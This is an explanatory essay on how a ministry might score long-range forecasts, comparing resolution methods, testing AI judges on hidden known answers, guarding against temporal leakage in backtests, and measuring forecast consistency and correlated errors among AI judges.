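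In one of the mini-grants projects, David Rhys-Bernard collected 25,000 forecasts about the effects of seven randomised experiments and found that forecasters strongly overestimated how closely short-run results were related to long-run ones. A judge who makes the same mistake will pay too much for promising early results, and investors who expect that will pay too much for the certificates.

The foundation could make Alexander's offer to the Indian project its general rule, paying for part of each programme in 2031 and letting investors keep the remaining certificates until 2046. But waiting that long would be expensive, because an investor who could earn 7% a year elsewhere will put up $1 million today only if she expects to receive about $3.9 million in twenty years.

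## Where does judgement enter each method, and how can it be checked?

Every method that avoids waiting until 2046 starts from something people can observe. A proxy question uses laboratory results from 2029, and a buyer of impact certificates looks at how a programme has gone so far. Someone then has to judge how the observation bears on the ministry's question. The table compares the methods for programme A, with ordinary scoring in the first row.

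| Method | What is observed | What is judged | Who judges | When | What a forecaster is paid to predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scoring | Hospital records up to 2046 | Which deaths resistance caused | Statisticians | After 2046 | The published figure |
| Proxy question | Resistance in 2029 | How resistance bears on later deaths | Forecasters | Before 2029 | Resistance in 2029 |
| Surrogate index | Early results, and older records of late ones | Whether the old relation still holds | Analysts | When early results arrive | The index |
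| Near-term record | Answers to short questions | Whether skill lasts to 2046 | The ministry | About 2029 | The short questions |
| Reciprocal scoring | Other people's forecasts | How likely deaths are to fall | The other team | Within days | The other team's median |
| Resolution panel | Evidence up to 2046 | What happened, and what B would have done | Epidemiologists | 2046 | The panel's verdict |
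| AI resolver | Documents a model finds | Which sources count and what they imply | The model | Now or later | The model's verdict |
| Retroactive funding | Results so far | What the programme achieved and was worth | The funder | 2031 or 2036 | What the funder will pay |

The last column determines what an adviser's score means. Suppose an adviser privately gives L, the promised fall in deaths, a 30% chance. If the ministry scores her on deaths in 2046, she does best to report 30%. If it scores her on the verdict of a panel that errs one time in ten, her best report is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 34%. If it scores her against another team's median, which she expects to be 60%, she should report 60%. A proxy question isn't about L, so her answer needn't reveal her view of it. Under any of the last three schemes, she could earn a nearly perfect score by predicting the panel, her peers or the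 laboratories, and the ministry might never learn that she doubted the programme.

### What counts as ground truth?

Forecasters disagree about whether a verdict from a panel or an AI judge counts as ground truth. On the stricter view, only observed outcomes count, and organisers should leave a question unscored if no observation can settle it. The main argument for this view is that forecasters can otherwise claim success whatever happens, like the pundits Manheim describes in *Systematizing Epistemics*, who predict "increased Chinese aggression" and then rate themselves highly. A forecast that someone will die in a clash between countries in the South China Sea by December is much harder to reinterpret afterwards. Panels and AI judges bring back some of that freedom to interpret. They may also share the forecasters' beliefs, in which case they would score a mistaken consensus as correct,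 whereas observed outcomes such as deaths don't depend on what experts believe.

The opposing view is that every resolution involves some interpretation, so what matters is how reliable that interpretation is. Manheim argues that any system has to trust somebody, and that detailed rules only move the trust to the people who write them. The ministry's question supports this view, since the 2046 figure will come from a statistical model of deaths that nobody counts directly. Careful wording can't prevent every problem, and Bosse and colleagues put the share of questions that Metaculus has had to annul at about 8%.

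The second view describes actual practice better, but it depends on the first. We can't know that a judge errs 5% of the time without comparing its verdicts with undisputed answers, most of which are observed outcomes. Someone can also go back to the hospital records if statisticians misjudge the deaths in 2046, whereas a panel's mistake about what programme B would have done can only be challenged with another opinion.

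The ministry would still do better to score the advice about B, report the result separately from scores on observed outcomes, and publish whatever it knows about the judge's error rate. The strict view would leave it with no score for that advice, which concerns half of its decision.

### Testing a judge on known answers

The ministry can estimate that error rate by mixing questions with known answers into the ones it wants judged, without telling the panel or the model which are which. This tests the judge, whose answers random audits use to test forecasters.

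A judge who gets every question right in a small test of 50 hidden questions could still have a true error rate of nearly 6%, high enough to make most Yes verdicts on rare events wrong. The test also needs plenty of events that did happen, because a judge that always says No will score well if few of them did. The answers must be new to the judge, because a test of an AI model measures its memory if the answers were in its training data.

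Known answers can also reveal which advisers a judge overrates or underrates. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had strong models from several companies mark other models' multiple-choice answers, each using its own answers as the key. Each judge overrated weaker models because it marked the mistakes they shared with it as correct. It underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers as wrong when its own were wrong. A ministry whose adviser is more capable than its judge should expect the judge to underrate the adviser, and without known answers the adviser would appear to be at fault.

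### Replaying the past

Hidden questions test a judge, but the ministry may want to test a whole method. It could pretend that the year is 2005, choose proxy questions for 2008, collect forecasts, and see whether the forecasters who did well on those questions were also right about 2025. This wouldn't work with human forecasters, who know too much about what happened after 2005. It might work with AI forecasters if an organiser could keep what happened later from them, but information about the outcome can reach them in at least three ways.

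Search can leak later information to models being tested on resolved questions. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) examined more than 73,000 pages that Google and DuckDuckGo returned for about 390 such questions, using date filters meant to exclude anything after a cutoff. The filters let through enough later information to substantially inflate the models' measured accuracy. Some leaks are hard to spot. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a search that returned an article on how the US Electoral College works, which was relevant only because of the events of 6 January 2021.

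The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that a company that shut down in 2024 will hardly appear in 2025 news. Anyone who writes test questions from that news will seldom ask about it, although in 2024 people could reasonably have asked how it would do the next year. A forecaster who knows how the questions were chosen can infer that the companies in them survived. The proposed remedy is to use only questions that the organiser could have resolved whatever the outcome.

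The third leak is the model's own memory. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) concludes that telling a model to ignore what it knows does not reproduce real ignorance.

In *Hindcast*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) try to prevent both search and memory leaks. They have a model forecast resolved Polymarket questions as of a chosen past date, using only a fixed archive of Reddit posts written before that date. They score each forecast against both the outcome and the market price on that date, which shows whether the model did better than people forecasting from the same date. But the model's training must have ended before the chosen date, so for current models the test covers months rather than decades.

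### Models trained only on old text

For longer periods, someone has to train a model on text that excludes the later years. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 7.2 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, trained on text from 1700 to 1913. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on text up to the end of 1930. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents twelve small models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024, and *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* presents a series with a new version for every month of the same period.

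To check that their models' training text really stopped at the cutoff, both historical projects measured how well the models predicted the wording of short descriptions of events. Levine and colleagues used nearly 5,000 events from the *New York Times*. Their model predicted the wording less well for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and its performance levelled off after that. Luo and colleagues used 2,344 events and found a similar decline in models trained on old text, while a modern model's performance stayed comparatively flat.

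The cutoffs are imperfect because some scanned books have modern introductions or wrong dates. The 1930 model can produce some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. Training a model to hold a conversation can also introduce modern habits. Levine and colleagues used a current Claude model to rate their model's answers, and after this training an early version answered in listicles. Luo and colleagues allowed only answers that used words from a pre-1913 source and a short list of function words.

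Dated models can also show how much a leak improves predictions. *DatedGPT* had models predict stock returns from 61,000 headlines. Models whose training text covered the period being predicted had a statistically significant advantage of about 0.26 percentage points per standard deviation.

The ministry could use a model from 2013 to forecast deaths from resistance in 2021, for which estimates exist. It could then test whether the proxies that looked informative in 2013 were, and whether reciprocal scoring would have picked out the most accurate forecasts. The 1930 model would allow a test over a much longer period, but its text contains nothing useful on the subject because it ends before penicillin came into general use.

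These models are also far weaker than a 2026 adviser. On a set of hard school science questions where guessing gets about 25%, the 1913 model scored 28% and the 1930 model 36%, compared with 52% for a modern model smaller than either. The models in the monthly series do better and come close to ordinary models of their size, but they have only 4 billion parameters. If such a model forecasts badly, the ministry learns little about its own adviser. It learns more by comparing methods, since every method would use the same weak forecasters.

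Even a perfect replay covers only one history, so a single event such as the pandemic can determine how well a method performs on hundreds of questions.

### Checking forecasts for consistency

The ministry can check whether an adviser's forecasts contradict each other before any of them resolve. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a model that puts Argentina's chance of winning the World Cup at 50%. To be consistent, the model must also give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though the check doesn't show which.

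They tested two OpenAI models on 380 questions with four checks. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to one. Rewording a question should not change the answer. Forecasts of running totals, such as the number of people who have climbed Everest, should never fall in later years. Conditional forecasts should obey Bayes' rule, P(A|B) × P(B) = P(B|A) × P(A). The table shows how often each model broke a rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

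| Check | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Opposites add up to one | 53% | 11% |
| Rewording makes no difference | 31% | 13% |
| Totals move in the right direction | 42% | 16% |
| Bayes' rule | 69% | 59% |

The last row looks worse partly because Fluri and colleagues measured it by the square root of the difference between the two sides, so a gap of only 0.04 counts as a strong violation. For the rewording check, they asked the same question four times in the same words, and random variation explained less than a fifth of the strong violations.

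Both models are now old, and current ones probably fail simple checks less often, but even a highly skilled system can be inconsistent. Fluri and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess better than any human, on 200,000 positions that they rotated and mirrored in ways that don't affect the game. In 0.6% of them, its assessment changed by more than 0.25 on a scale where −1 is a certain loss and 1 a certain win. A contradiction therefore shows a mistake in a particular answer, but the adviser may still be very good overall.

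Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured contradictions by the money someone could make from them. Say an adviser gives a 70% chance that deaths will fall by a fifth and, when asked separately, a 50% chance that they won't. Anyone could sell her a $1 bet on each side for $1.20 in total and pay out only $1, whatever happens. Their measure is the guaranteed profit in a market that uses logarithmic scores, which penalises contradictions more when the probabilities are close to 0 or 1:

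−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

Here p is the forecast for the event and q the forecast for its opposite. The adviser's 70% and 50% give 0.043. Paleka and colleagues count a value of 0.01 or more as a failure, and forecasts of 50% and 60% would give about 0.01. By that standard, OpenAI's o1-mini failed more than half of these checks.

The paper then tests whether consistent forecasters are also accurate by correlating the size of the contradictions with the Brier score, across a range of models, on two sets of questions that resolved in mid-2024. A higher number in the table means the check was a better guide to accuracy.

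| Measure | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions written from news |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional forecasts fit together | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Rewording makes no difference | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Opposites add up to one | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on a general knowledge exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The check in the first row is whether P(S) × P(L|S) equals the forecast that S and L both happen. The ministry can use it immediately, even for programme B, where there will never be an outcome to test the forecasts against.

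The last row is a reason for caution, because a general exam predicted accuracy almost as well as all ten checks combined. Much of the correlation may therefore reflect the models' general ability. The conditional check predicted accuracy clearly better than the exam, but it was the best of ten checks tested on a small set of forecasters, and the questions resolved within months.

An adviser can also easily be consistent without being accurate. One who says 50% to everything passes several of the checks, including the first two in Fluri and colleagues' table. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that corrected its own contradictions. It became more consistent on the rules they had corrected for, but neither its consistency on other rules nor its accuracy reliably improved. Fluri and colleagues had similarly found that instructions that cut GPT-4's failures on opposites from 11% to 3%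 raised its failures on rewording from 13% to 17%. A developer who trains a model on these checks would therefore make them less useful for judging it. The ministry should keep some of its checks private and treat a failure as a reason to question the adviser, but give a pass much less weight.

Paleka and colleagues have also published 3,000 consistency checks built from 900 questions that resolve by the end of 2028. Once the questions resolve, researchers can test whether the link between consistency and accuracy holds over several years.

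### Why adding judges helps less than it seems

If one judge is unreliable, the natural response is to ask a second. Two judges who each err 10% of the time will both be wrong on 1% of questions, provided that their mistakes are independent. If both have an error rate of e and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both are wrong is

e² + ρ × e(1 − e)

If two judges each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%, of questions. Adding the second judge therefore cuts undetected errors from 10% to 5.5%, whereas an independent judge would cut them to 1%. When the two correlated judges agree, they are wrong about 6% of the time, compared with about 1% for independent judges.

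By the same arithmetic, n judges with correlation ρ are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. This number can't exceed 1/ρ however many judges the ministry adds, so a panel with a correlation of 0.5 can never match more than two independent judges.

Several groups have measured the correlation for AI judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better and compared their choices with trusted labels. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked models whether one sentence follows from another. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) covers juries made of copies of a single model. The last column applies the formula, using five copies for the final row.

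| Judges | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 out of 3 |
| Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 out of 9 |
| Five small open models, each with two sets of instructions | 0.21 | 3.5 out of 10 |
| Copies of one small Qwen model | 0.94–0.97 | About 1 out of 5 |

The most accurate AI judges are also the most likely to make the same mistakes. The judges in the first row come from three different companies and were each right about 92% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 models and also found that more accurate models agreed on their mistakes more often. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33%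 by chance.

Unanimity is also weaker evidence than it looks. Kohli's nine judges all agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 91% of those. Nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never be unanimous and wrong. Some of the shared mistakes may be defensible, because the "right" answer was again a matter of judgement. It was whatever most of 100 human readers had chosen, and the readers often disagreed.

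A majority vote can be less accurate than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions about Colombian law, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. When models erred on a question, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

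Organisers can look for judges that differ more. Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, which raised the panel's equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The larger panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, slightly below the 93.3% for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone, because the small models were much less accurate. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) suggests choosing judges by how differently they write. Tieman and Markou compressed pairs of models' answers to open-ended prompts to measure how much structure the answers shared. Among 38 models, the pairs with the least shared structure had about half as many excess errors in common on other tests as the pairs with the most, though still more than chance would produce.

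The ministry should therefore record how often each judge gets the hidden questions wrong and how often judges get the same ones wrong. It can then rely on the best judge and use the others mainly to find disputed cases for people to examine. People who have worked in the hospitals concerned may add more than a tenth model would, because some of what they know was never written down.

### From short questions to long ones

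All of these checks use questions that somebody can already answer, and a judge that is reliable on those may be less reliable on questions that nobody can answer yet. In Hossain and colleagues' main test, three leading models were right 92% of the time. On a second set of comparisons, from a dataset about safety, the same models were right only 71% of the time, and their majority vote was right 68% of the time. In both sets, the judge had to choose the better of two responses, and there were trusted answers to check against. Deciding what programme B would have done by 2046 differs from these two tasks much more than they differ from each other.

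There is reason to expect a judge to do worse on questions without known answers. When someone has recorded a question's outcome, other evidence is usually plentiful too. Developers can also find and correct a model's mistakes on such questions, while its mistakes about counterfactuals go unnoticed. A judge's score on known questions is a surrogate for its reliability on the others, and improving a surrogate can make the outcome worse, as happened with the heart drugs.

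The ministry can narrow the gap by making its hidden questions more like the real ones. Randomised trials are useful here because they estimate what would have happened without a treatment. The ministry could find hospital-programme trials whose results are not yet public, give the judge only the evidence from before each trial, and compare the judge's estimate of the effect with the trial's. A judge that does well has shown some skill at estimating counterfactuals, which can't be tested with questions that are settled by looking up events. But some gap would remain, because most trials follow patients for a few years at most, and researchers tend to run them where the answer is in doubt and the effect is measurable.

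The ministry could also measure how the judge's accuracy declines with time. If replays of the past showed that the judge was right on 94% of two-year questions, 90% of four-year questions and 82% of eight-year questions, extending the straight line to twenty years would give 58%, hardly better than a coin toss. If the decline levelled off after eight years, the figure might be closer to 80%. Three data points aren't enough to tell which is right, so the ministry would have to forecast the judge's accuracy at twenty years before deciding how far to trust it.
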